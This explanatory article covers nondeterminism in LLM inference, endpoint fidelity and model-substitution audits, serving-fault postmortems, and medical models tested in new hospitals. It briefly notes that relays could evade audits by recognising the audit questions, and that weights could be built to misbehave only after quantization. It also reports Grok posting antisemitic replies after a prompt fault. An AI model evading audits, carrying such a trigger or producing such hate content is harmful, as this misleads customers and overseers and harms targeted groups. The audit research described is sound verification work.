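This can happen even at temperature 0, the setting at which the software always takes the most probable token. At higher temperatures it draws tokens at random according to their probabilities, so answers vary even if every logit is identical, unless the software ties its random numbers to the individual request.

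The order of additions can change even when the model, software and question stay the same. In training, it can depend on which of a graphics processor's units finishes first. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, argues that when a finished model answers questions, the usual cause is instead batch size, the number of requests processed together. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on a graphics processor gave identical results. The result changed when the same input was part of a larger batch, because the software divides long sums differently for different batch sizes. A customer's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server. Batch size does not explain every case, since Qi and colleagues found that one widely used attention library gave varying answers even when a single request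 ran alone.

In Thinking Machines Lab's main test, a large Qwen model answered "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. It produced 80 different answers, which all matched for the first 102 tokens. They split at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

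### The size of the effect and the cost of removing it

For short answers, the effect is usually small. Qi and colleagues tested 188 requests that required a model to call a piece of software, and changing the batch shape altered two of the calls. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that changing the batch size altered five or six of 225 answers, depending on how the model gave its answer. Some changes corrected wrong answers and others introduced errors, so the number of correct answers changed by at most three.

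Rounding is more likely to change a long answer than a short one. If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, two runs of a 20-token answer will differ about 0.2% of the time, but two runs of a 10,000-token answer will differ 63% of the time. Yuan and colleagues measured this effect in models that write out long chains of reasoning, running each model at temperature 0 in 12 configurations that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, the accuracy of one 7-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the configurations. The length of its answer to a typical question had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

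AIME has only 30 questions, so 9.15 points is a little under three questions. On the 500 problems in MATH500, the same model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.04 points. Models that answered without long reasoning varied by less than 2 points on AIME. These figures show how unreliable a single run of a small test can be, but not that rounding makes models worse on average.

Ordinary settings can have a much larger effect. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one set of weights had an accuracy of 0.08% on a mathematics test when the software stopped each answer after eight tokens, and 93.18% when it allowed 1,024. The example is extreme, but it shows why a test score is of little use without the settings used to produce it.

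Operators can remove the variation, but doing so slows the server. In Thinking Machines Lab's test, fixing the order of additions increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 42. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) found that SGLang, a popular serving program, processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second in its reproducible mode. In another of the paper's tests, only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, but the mode slowed all of them and total output fell by 56%. *CoRun* (2026) attributes most of the extra time in such modes to matrix multiplication and attention.

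Newer methods add less overhead because they protect only the requests that need it. Gond and colleagues let the server generate tokens the usual fast way, then recheck them in groups of fixed size and redo any that don't match. In the test with 11 requests, this produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 931 without protection. Qi and colleagues pad each batch to keep its shape constant, which increased response time by 0.5% to 0.8% over ordinary batching in their main comparison.

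The savings come with narrower guarantees. Qi and colleagues' method gives identical answers only while the hardware, software and batch size stay fixed. Thinking Machines Lab's method allows the batch size to change, but its results still depend on the type of graphics processor. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes this limitation and proposes a way to get identical results across types. Yuan and colleagues found that calculating with 32-bit numbers removed nearly all the variation across their 12 configurations, but took more memory and time. They reduce the memory needed by storing the weights in 16 bits and expanding them only for each calculation.

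*DiFR* (2025) explains that an auditor with the same model, software and hardware can check another party's work by rerunning a request and looking for an exact match. Providers of hosted models often use different software and hardware, so an auditor comparing them has to allow for some numerical noise.

### Comparing hosted copies of a model

Customers of a hosted model have no file to check, so they can only measure the endpoint, which is one provider's deployment of the model with its own precision, settings and serving stack.

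Endpoints for the same model can differ in more than the quality of their answers. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) analyzed hosted open models using data that the service AI Ping collected in the last quarter of 2025. Providers often charged similar prices but differed in speed, the amount of text they accepted and the programming interfaces they supported. Some providers had slow responses less than 0.3% of the time, and others nearly 5%. Some failed requests returned a success code and an empty reply, which an application could mistake for a real answer. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were equally good, and they caution that a shared model name does not prove that providers run the same weights. Several of them work for the company behind AI Ping, which they disclose as a possible conflict of interest.

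Gao, Wang and Yu (2026), in *Token Arena*, measured the accuracy of answers from 19 endpoints that served gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. Accuracy ranged from 80.5% to 86.2% on the programming test HumanEval+ and from 41.5% to 51.0% on AIME 2025, a gap of 9.5 points. The paper's abstract and some other passages give the AIME gap as 12.5 points, but its table of results does not support that number.

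A gap of 9.5 points is about three questions on a 30-question test, and Yuan and colleagues' results show that rounding alone could produce a gap that large between two single runs. The pattern across endpoints is better evidence. Six of the 19 had labels such as "Turbo", "Fast" or "FP8", which indicate faster service or 8-bit arithmetic. On average, they scored 9.0 points lower on AIME and 5.5 points lower on MATH-500 than the other 13, which used 16-bit arithmetic. Given the overall range, endpoints within each group must have had almost the same AIME score. Such close agreement would be surprising if each score came from a single run, but if the scores are reliable, lower precision probably explains most of the gap.

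Gao and colleagues also compared the endpoints' token probabilities on 1,024 fixed prompts. Their fidelity score for an endpoint $e$ is

$$F(e) = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}(P_e \,\Vert\, P_{\mathrm{ref}})}{Z}\right),$$

where $P_e$ and $P_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the token probabilities of the endpoint and the reference, $\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{sym}}$ is a symmetric version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and $Z$ is a constant that sets the scale. The 16-bit endpoints averaged 99.7 and the others 92.1. Gao and colleagues present this as a way to detect quantization that providers don't disclose, although the six endpoints in this comparison carried labels that hinted at it. The reference was also another company's endpoint, so a high score shows agreement with that company's service and not necessarily with the weights that OpenAI released.

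### Testing whether an endpoint matches a reference

Many endpoints return only text, without probabilities. Because their answers vary anyway, one different answer proves nothing, and an auditor has to compare many answers from each side. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) treats this as a two-sample test, a standard problem in statistics. If $P$ is the distribution of the reference's answers to a set of prompts and $Q$ is the distribution of the endpoint's answers, the test chooses between

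$$H_0 : P = Q \qquad \text{and} \qquad H_1 : P \ne Q.$$

Suppose an auditor asks the reference model and the endpoint to name a fruit 100 times each. The reference answers "apple" 60 times and the endpoint 40 times. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the auditor can pool the 200 answers, repeatedly split them at random into two groups of 100, and count the apples in each group. Fewer than 1% of such splits produce a difference of 20 or more, which is good evidence that the distributions differ. A real audit uses many prompts and compares whole passages of text. *Model Equality Testing* comes with a public dataset of a million answers from five models, including quantized and watermarked versions, so that others can develop better tests.

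Model Equality Testing can show that an endpoint's answers differ from the reference's, but not why. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with themselves under six combinations of system prompt, temperature and added documents, and the test reported a difference in 29 of 30 trials. The paper counts these as false alarms because the underlying model was the same. But a new system prompt or temperature changes the distribution of answers, which is what the test was designed to detect, so many of the alarms may be correct. They are false only if the auditor wants to know whether a provider has substituted another model.

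Fang and colleagues designed their own method for that narrower question. It tests relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models and could save money by secretly using a cheaper one. The auditor asks the official service for obscure numerical facts and keeps the questions it answers the same way each time, right or wrong. Other models are less likely to give those answers, so the auditor then asks the relay the same questions and counts how many of its answers differ.

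The official service doesn't always agree with itself either, so the method first measures how often it disagrees with its own earlier answers and calculates a cautious upper limit $p_0$ for that rate. If the relay disagrees on $k$ of $n$ questions, the method calculates

$$p_{\text{audit}} = \Pr(X \ge k), \qquad X \sim \mathrm{Binomial}(n, p_0),$$

and flags the relay if this probability is below 5%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 there were 224 questions, and the official service disagreed with itself on 1.3% of them, or about three. This gives an upper limit of about 4.4%. One relay disagreed on 5.4% of the questions and passed, because chance could easily explain so small an excess. Another disagreed on 13.4%, which chance almost certainly can't explain.

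In controlled tests with 16 models, the method caught all 155 substitutions that could plausibly benefit a relay. It raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself or in the 30 trials with varied prompts and settings. Fang and colleagues then audited real relays and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms. Six of the seven flagged endpoints advertised Claude models. On seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at two price levels, the method flagged five of the cheaper offers and one of the more expensive ones. This looks like substitution for profit, but Fang and colleagues caution that establishing the cause would require other evidence.

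A relay that passes may still use another model for some requests. In simulations, the method caught a relay 95% of the time only when the relay sent at least 15% to 34% of its traffic, depending on the models, to a budget model. A relay that recognized the audit questions could also send only those to the genuine model. And because the method deliberately tolerates differences in settings and serving software, a pass doesn't rule out every change that a more sensitive test might detect.

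Despite these limits, an exact rebuild proves that a quantized file came from the stated weights and settings, and a passed audit is evidence that an endpoint behaves like its reference. Customers then have more reason to rely on tests of the reference, but no more reason to think the reference behaves well. An endpoint can pass Fang and colleagues' audit by repeating the official model's factual mistakes. If a publisher prepares the original weights so that the model misbehaves only after quantization, an exact rebuild will reproduce that misbehavior.

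## Incident reports from services whose weights had not changed

Customers can measure whether a hosted model differs from a reference copy, but usually only the company that runs it can find out why. After a serious fault, its engineers sometimes publish a postmortem, an account of what failed and how they fixed it. Two detailed postmortems from Anthropic describe periods when changes to the software around its Claude models made their answers worse.

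### Three serving faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones at first, and began investigating only in late August, when they had become more frequent. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces the decline to three separate faults.

The earliest problem was in routing. On August 5, some requests for the Sonnet 4 model began going to servers configured for an upcoming feature that would let the model read a million tokens at once. At first, this affected only 0.8% of requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests among servers unexpectedly sent many more to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on August 31, the share reached 16%.

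The router also tended to send a user's follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got far more bad answers than others. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Such errors were much rarer for customers who reached Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, where they peaked at 0.18% of requests.

On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI processors. The servers then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely. A user who asked a question in English might find a Thai word in the middle of the answer, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

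### How a compiler fault removed the most probable token

The remaining fault was in how the software chose tokens. Claude's serving software ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the top ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold such as 0.99, and draws one of them at random. The models are too large for a single chip, so the software must combine probabilities from many chips to rank the tokens.

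In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature 0, a setting that should always select that token. The model calculated probabilities in bfloat16, but the compiler converted some operations to 32-bit precision, which the processor handles faster. Different steps could therefore use different values for the same probability.

As a simplified example, suppose one step computes a highest probability of 0.5012, and the next keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second step reads the token's probability in bfloat16, it gets 0.5, because the format has no values between 0.5 and about 0.5039. The most probable token then falls below the threshold, and the step drops it.

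Anthropic's engineers added a workaround for a problem at temperature 0. In August 2025, after tracing the problem to mixed numerical precisions, they rewrote the code that selects tokens and removed the workaround, which seemed unnecessary. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in another operation, approximate top-k.

This operation finds the most probable tokens quickly by tolerating mistakes among the least probable candidates. The bug sometimes made it return completely wrong results and leave out the most probable token, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations.

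If $K$ is the set of tokens that the software keeps and $p_i$ is the model's probability for token $i$, the chance of drawing that token is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in K} p_j}.$$

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is", and the software keeps "Paris" with probability 0.96, "located" with 0.02 and "called" with 0.01. It then draws "Paris" 97% of the time. If the bug removes "Paris" and leaves the other two, the software draws "located" 67% of the time, even though the model's probabilities haven't changed.

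The bug was hard to find because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in Opus 3 because users' complaints were consistent with it. The company never reproduced the bug in Sonnet 4 but restored the earlier code there as a precaution. It also switched to an exact version of top-k, which no longer slowed the servers much.

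Anthropic attributes all three faults to infrastructure. In *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, the software developer Simon Willison notes that Anthropic has previously given assurances that it does not change a released model's weights without changing the version number. The evidence for unchanged weights is strongest for the corrupted tokens and the compiler fault, which engineers addressed by undoing changes to the serving software. It is weaker for the routing fault, because Anthropic doesn't say whether the long-context servers held the same weights as the others.

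### Why the tests missed the serving faults

Before these changes reached all users, Anthropic's normal process included benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance measurements, spot checks by engineers and an initial release to small groups. It concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

Noise can easily hide such a fault. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy falls by 0.16 percentage points, and if 16% are, it falls by 3.2 points. On a 500-question test, chance produces a standard deviation of 1.8 points. A single run would almost certainly miss the smaller drop and could easily miss the larger one.

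Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes. In the example about France, the model might continue "located on the Seine and is called Paris", which a benchmark would still mark as correct. A test sent directly to a correctly configured server can't detect a routing error. Anthropic said it would start running quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve real users, partly to catch such errors.

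Users' complaints were the main warning, but they were confusing because the faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. In its status notes, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users whose detailed reports had helped it isolate the bugs.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

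In March and April 2026, Claude Code users again complained of a general decline in quality. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the decline to three changes to the product's harness and says the API was not affected. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) adds that the weights were not affected either.

The harness sends the model a setting for how much reasoning to do. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at the high setting the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results but much faster answers on most tasks. Anthropic misjudged how much users would mind the loss of quality. It explained the change inside the program and later made the setting easier to find, but most users kept the default,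 and Anthropic eventually changed it back to high.

On March 26, Anthropic changed how Claude Code resumes a session after more than an hour of inactivity. The program normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can see why it made each edit. The new code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. A bug made it delete old reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block. As the session continued, the model had less and less of a record of why it had acted as it did. Users noticed that it forgot things, repeated itself and chose odd tools.

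This change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Engineers took over a week to find and confirm the cause. They later had two Claude models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it also had the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

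The last change, on April 16, added an instruction to the system prompt to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and to limit final responses to 100 words unless the task required more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without finding a decline. After users complained, its engineers removed individual lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations. They found a 3% drop on one evaluation for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the instruction.

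This experiment is especially useful because it separates the effect of the new instruction from the effect of new weights. Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as the instruction, so users who switched to it got both changes at once and couldn't tell which one caused any difference they noticed. The engineers tested each model with and without the instruction. However, Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation or say how many questions it had. A 3% drop on one evaluation out of many could be partly chance, though this is less likely because it appeared in both models.

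### Grok's old instructions

A change to a prompt can also do much more obvious damage. Grok is a chatbot made by xAI that users of the social network X can summon by writing "@grok" in a post. On July 8, 2025, it posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

The website *groks instructies* reproduces xAI's full explanation. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, xAI updated code that prepares input for the bot, which unintentionally added old instructions to the prompt. Engineers experimented with removing parts of the instructions to find the harmful ones. They blamed a line about being unafraid to offend "people who are politically correct", and others about reflecting the tone of a post and keeping the reply engaging. When a thread already contained hate speech, these instructions led Grok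 to join in.

xAI normally tests a new language model by itself, then tests it again connected to the bot with its special system prompt. The second round includes deliberate attempts to provoke bad behavior. xAI doesn't say whether the July 7 update went through any of this. Tests of the model with its intended prompt would not have covered the old instructions.

xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". Its report that no other service using its models was affected is some evidence for this. xAI also deleted the instructions and simulated the original threads again to confirm that the problem was gone. This test is good evidence that the instructions were necessary for the bad replies, but how a model responds to an instruction to be offensive also depends on its training. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, concludes that Grok's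 training probably played a role. She also notes that over the July 4 weekend xAI had told the bot not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims.

xAI's explanation does not mention that earlier change. In the Office of Senator Hickenlooper's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), members of Congress asked how xAI had tested the July 4 update and whether those tests had given any warning. The Grok incident is therefore weaker evidence about unchanged weights than Anthropic's experiment with the length limit.

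### Similar incidents at OpenAI

OpenAI received complaints about its programming tool, Codex, in the fall of 2025. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, by Codex team lead Thibault Sottiaux (Tibo, 2025), reports that a week of full-time investigation found several small causes but no single large one. A bug in token selection made the model switch languages mid-answer in less than 0.25% of sessions. Some older hardware also gave slightly worse results, and OpenAI stopped using it.

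The investigation missed another fault that was already in the product. Fitch (2026), an outside developer, found that a security measure in Codex removed settings that other programs use to find their software libraries. When Codex ran a developer's tools, they could silently load different libraries and run much slower. Fitch reported the fault with a way to reproduce it, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day.

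OpenAI has said less about later incidents. In May 2026, Sottiaux announced fixes for two problems that could explain about 48 hours of worse performance by GPT-5.5 in Codex, but he didn't say what the problems were, according to Editor J's *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (2026). In September, he announced that his team had worked with users to find and fix several defects behind complaints about GPT-6 Astra, according to Sina's *OpenAI Codex产品负责人：已修复Astra多项质量问题，今日午夜前将重置* (2026). The first notice in OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), from October 27, gives neither a cause nor the share of requests affected. These announcements show that such incidents continue, but they don't establish that the weights stayed the same.

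The better-documented faults lasted for very different lengths of time.

| Fault | Period | Duration | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | Aug 5 – Sept 4, 2025, longer on other clouds | 30 days | Users |
| Corrupted Claude tokens | Aug 25 – Sept 2, 2025 | 8 days | Users |
| Compiler fault | Aug 26 – Sept 4 (Haiku 3.5) or Sept 12 (Opus 3), 2025 | 9 or 17 days | Anthropic (Haiku 3.5), users (Opus 3) |
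| Lower reasoning effort in Claude Code | March 4 – April 7, 2026 | 34 days | Users |
| Repeated deletion of reasoning | March 26 – April 10, 2026 | 15 days | Users |
| Length limit in the system prompt | April 16 – 20, 2026 | 4 days | Anthropic, while investigating complaints |
| Old instructions in Grok's prompt | July 7 – 8, 2025 | 16 hours | xAI's staff, by its own account |
| Missing library settings in Codex | Oct 1, 2025 – Jan 9, 2026 | 100 days | An outside developer |

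Grok's replies were so extreme that xAI switched the bot off within a day. Most of the subtler faults lasted for weeks. The length limit was an exception, probably because Anthropic was already looking for problems when it introduced the instruction.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from the companies responsible, and outsiders can rarely check it. A company may prefer to blame a software bug rather than its model or a decision to cut costs. Anthropic's accounts are more credible than most because the company admitted specific mistakes and described the mechanisms in detail. Its engineers also gave the compiler's developers a short program that reproduced the compiler bug.

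Even the best reports don't show how common such faults are, because companies mostly investigate problems that attract many complaints. They also give little information about how much harm the faults caused. The 16% figure is the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers in one hour, not the share that got bad answers. Anthropic gives no rate for the compiler fault or the deleted reasoning. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a model's behavior can change while its weights stay the same.

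### Verifying the whole stack

Since these faults were outside the weights, a company could try to verify everything else too. It could hash the compiler, the serving code, the routing rules, the system prompt and the default settings, list the hashes in a signed manifest, and record with each response which manifest was in force.

This would make faults easier to diagnose. In 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. If users complained about 2% of responses under one manifest and 6% under the next, engineers would know which changes to examine. During its Codex investigation, OpenAI improved its feedback tool so that engineers could trace a conversation to the hardware that had produced it.

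Verification could also block unapproved changes. In May 2025, Grok inserted false claims about hate crimes against white South Africans into answers on unrelated subjects. *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports xAI's explanation that an employee had bypassed its code review. If the servers had accepted only configurations signed by a reviewer, the employee would also have needed the reviewer's key.

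Whether a signature check would have stopped the bot in the July incident depends on what xAI had signed. If xAI had signed the approved prompt and its servers had checked the full set of instructions just before sending it to the model, the old instructions would have caused a mismatch, which could have stopped the bot. If xAI had instead signed the code that assembled the prompt, the check would have passed, because xAI had released that code itself.

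Anthropic's changes would have passed either check. It chose to lower the reasoning effort and limit the length of answers, and it released the faulty code for idle sessions believing it worked, so authorized people could have given every change a valid signature.

A changed hash also doesn't indicate whether the change is harmful. When OpenAI compared the exact tokens that Codex had sent to its models over several months, it found two extra line breaks around the description of the available tools, which it concluded did not affect performance. Two short sentences in Claude Code's prompt apparently made it worse at programming. A hash of the prompt would have changed in both cases. OpenAI also reviewed more than 100 code changes to a single interface during its investigation, so an alarm for every new hash would go off constantly.

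The component that changed may not be the one at fault. In the compiler incident, the comparison would have pointed to Anthropic's new code for selecting tokens. That code was meant to correct a real error, and the serious bug was in an older operation that the previous workaround had concealed. The older operation's hash would have been the same before and after.

Some faults are also intermittent, so the same verified stack can produce both good and bad responses while every hash stays the same. The compiler bug could spoil one response to a prompt but not the next. The code that deleted reasoning worked normally until a user left a session idle for an hour.

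A company could go further and refuse to sign any change that hadn't passed a set of tests, but this would help only if the tests could detect the fault. The length limit had passed several weeks of testing, so Anthropic could truthfully have signed a statement that its evaluations had found no decline. It discovered the 3% drop only when it ran more evaluations.

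## Studies of unchanged models used in new hospitals and other new settings

Most faults in the incident reports began when a company changed something around its model. In medicine, researchers can study what happens when the model stays the same, because many hospitals use "locked" models. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, defines a locked algorithm as one that gives the same result every time it receives the same input and does not change with use. A maker that alters such a model enough to affect its performance significantly has to apply for approval again, though under newer FDA guidance (2024) it can have a plan of future updates approved along with the device. Even so, *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions* (2026) describes most medical AI now in use as effectively locked.

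A locked model gives the same answer to the same X-ray in any hospital, but locking it does not control the scanners, patients and doctors, which may differ between hospitals. When researchers test a locked model somewhere new and find more errors than its maker reported, either the new setting is harder or the maker's tests understated the model's errors.

### Three kinds of shift

Let $x$ be the information that a model receives about a patient, and let $y$ be whether the patient has the disease.

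Under covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, a clinic may serve older patients than the hospital where the model was developed.

A disease can also become more or less common while patients with it look the same as before. In that case $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not. This affects how much doctors should trust an alert. If an alarm goes off for a share $s$ of ill patients and a share $f$ of healthy ones, and a share $\pi$ of all patients are ill, the chance that an alert is right is

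$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

An alarm that catches 60% of ill patients and goes off for 4% of healthy ones will be right in 51% of its alerts at a hospital where 6.4% of patients have the disease, but in only 22% at a hospital where 1.8% have it. Its AUC is the same in both hospitals, because AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, which doesn't depend on how many there are of each. A change in how common the disease is therefore can't by itself explain a fall in AUC within a single hospital.

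Finally, the relation between inputs and outcomes can change. If doctors redefine a disease, the same test results may lead to a different diagnosis, so the model's AUC can fall even if the patients are identical.

Real settings often differ in several ways at once. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) lists changes in patients, imaging hardware, diagnostic criteria and reporting standards as causes of drift, the gradual loss of performance in a deployed model.

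### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, a large supplier of hospital record software, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes it as a penalized regression with static coefficients, which means it multiplies facts about the patient by fixed numbers and adds up the results.

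*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's health system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. At an alert threshold of 6, it raised alerts for 18% of the stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. About 12% of the alerts were for patients who had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not already treated promptly with antibiotics.

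Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic developed the model. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and set its onset at the time a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a clinical definition and left out scores from after a clinician had acted.

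The timing matters because the model used antibiotics as one of its inputs, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. For example, a doctor might suspect sepsis at noon and order antibiotics, and the order might raise the patient's score at 12:15. An evaluation that includes the later score credits the model with recognizing a case of sepsis that the doctor had already recognized.

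Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined the start of sepsis differently. The fall from at least 0.76 to 0.63 therefore reflects both a change of hospital and a change in how researchers measured success. The model would probably have scored lower at Epic's own test sites too if Epic had used Michigan's definition.

Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study, partly because the researchers had chosen a low alert threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer alerts but missed more than 67% of the sepsis cases. The choice of threshold does not affect the AUC, which takes every threshold into account.

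Later tests gave very different results from one hospital to another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites external validations with AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that the model caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two county emergency departments in Texas, with a median lead time of zero minutes.

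Wong, Currey and colleagues provide better evidence about the effect of the setting. They ran the 2018 model silently at four US health systems and judged it by the same definition of sepsis at each. Its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. Because the model and the definition were the same, the variation must come mainly from differences between the hospitals, including their patients and how they record and treat illness.

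### The replacement for the sepsis model

Epic released a new version in 2022 that uses a large collection of decision trees and a clinical definition of sepsis. It also lets each hospital tune the model on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues found that the new version had AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92 across 227,091 patient visits at the four health systems, and that it performed better than the old one at every site.

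The model's performance still differed between hospitals. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed 37. At the same 60% detection rate, 26% of alerts were correct at Oregon Health & Science University, compared with 20% at MetroHealth in Cleveland. Oregon's alerts were correct more often because sepsis was over three times as common there, even though the model raised false alarms for a much larger share of Oregon's patients without sepsis.

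The researchers suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients reach the hospital. In Michigan, where the AUC was lowest, 39% of cases began in the emergency department, compared with 60% at MetroHealth, where it was highest. Laboratory routines also affected which cases the researchers could evaluate. Epic advises against relying on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so they had to exclude patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count yet. These patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases and 10% of Emory's.

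Local tuning complicates verification because each hospital that tunes the model ends up with different parameters, and therefore a different hash. A good result at one hospital no longer describes the exact model that another runs. All four health systems had tuned their copies, so the researchers could not say how well the model works without tuning. More than 100 organizations were still using the 2018 model in August 2025.

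### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Thailand has about 200 retina specialists for some 4.5 million people with diabetes, which can damage the retina and cause blindness. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to a specialist, who can take up to ten weeks to respond. Google developed a deep-learning system that could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at 11 Thai clinics. They found that the image quality the system required conflicted with what the clinics could provide. Beede's separate account, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (2020), describes eight months of regular visits and explains that differences in lighting affected the photographs.

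MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. Staff told patients with rejected images to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections at some clinics also delayed uploads. One nurse said her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

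Google had designed the system to reject poor images because a blurred or dark area might hide signs of disease. But dim rooms and busy nurses made rejections common enough to disrupt the clinics' work.

The system's medical judgments remained accurate. In *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022) followed 7,651 patients at nine Thai sites between December 2018 and March 2020. They compared the judgments of the system, and of the specialists who rechecked its images, with those of a separate group of retina specialists. The system detected sight-threatening disease with 94.7% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for the specialists who rechecked its images. It caught 91.4% of such cases, and they caught 84.8%.

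These findings are compatible because they measure different things. Accuracy does not include the time a patient loses traveling to another clinic or a nurse spends retaking a photograph. A study of accuracy alone would have missed the trouble in the clinics, but someone who looked only at the rejected images might have concluded that the system was bad at detecting disease.

The researchers addressed some of these problems without changing the model. During the study, they began having eye specialists review rejected images together with the patient's records, instead of automatically referring every patient whose images were rejected. However, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022), a commentary in *The Lancet Digital Health*, noted that slow connections and problems with cameras and their operators still had no validated solutions.

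### X-ray models that recognized the hospital

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) studied research models that no hospital was using. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

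A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two hospitals combined and 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was 0.805 on the new Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on the new NIH images alone. The drop from 0.931 to 0.815 is therefore not clear evidence that the network failed to transfer, because it did no worse in Indiana than at either training hospital.

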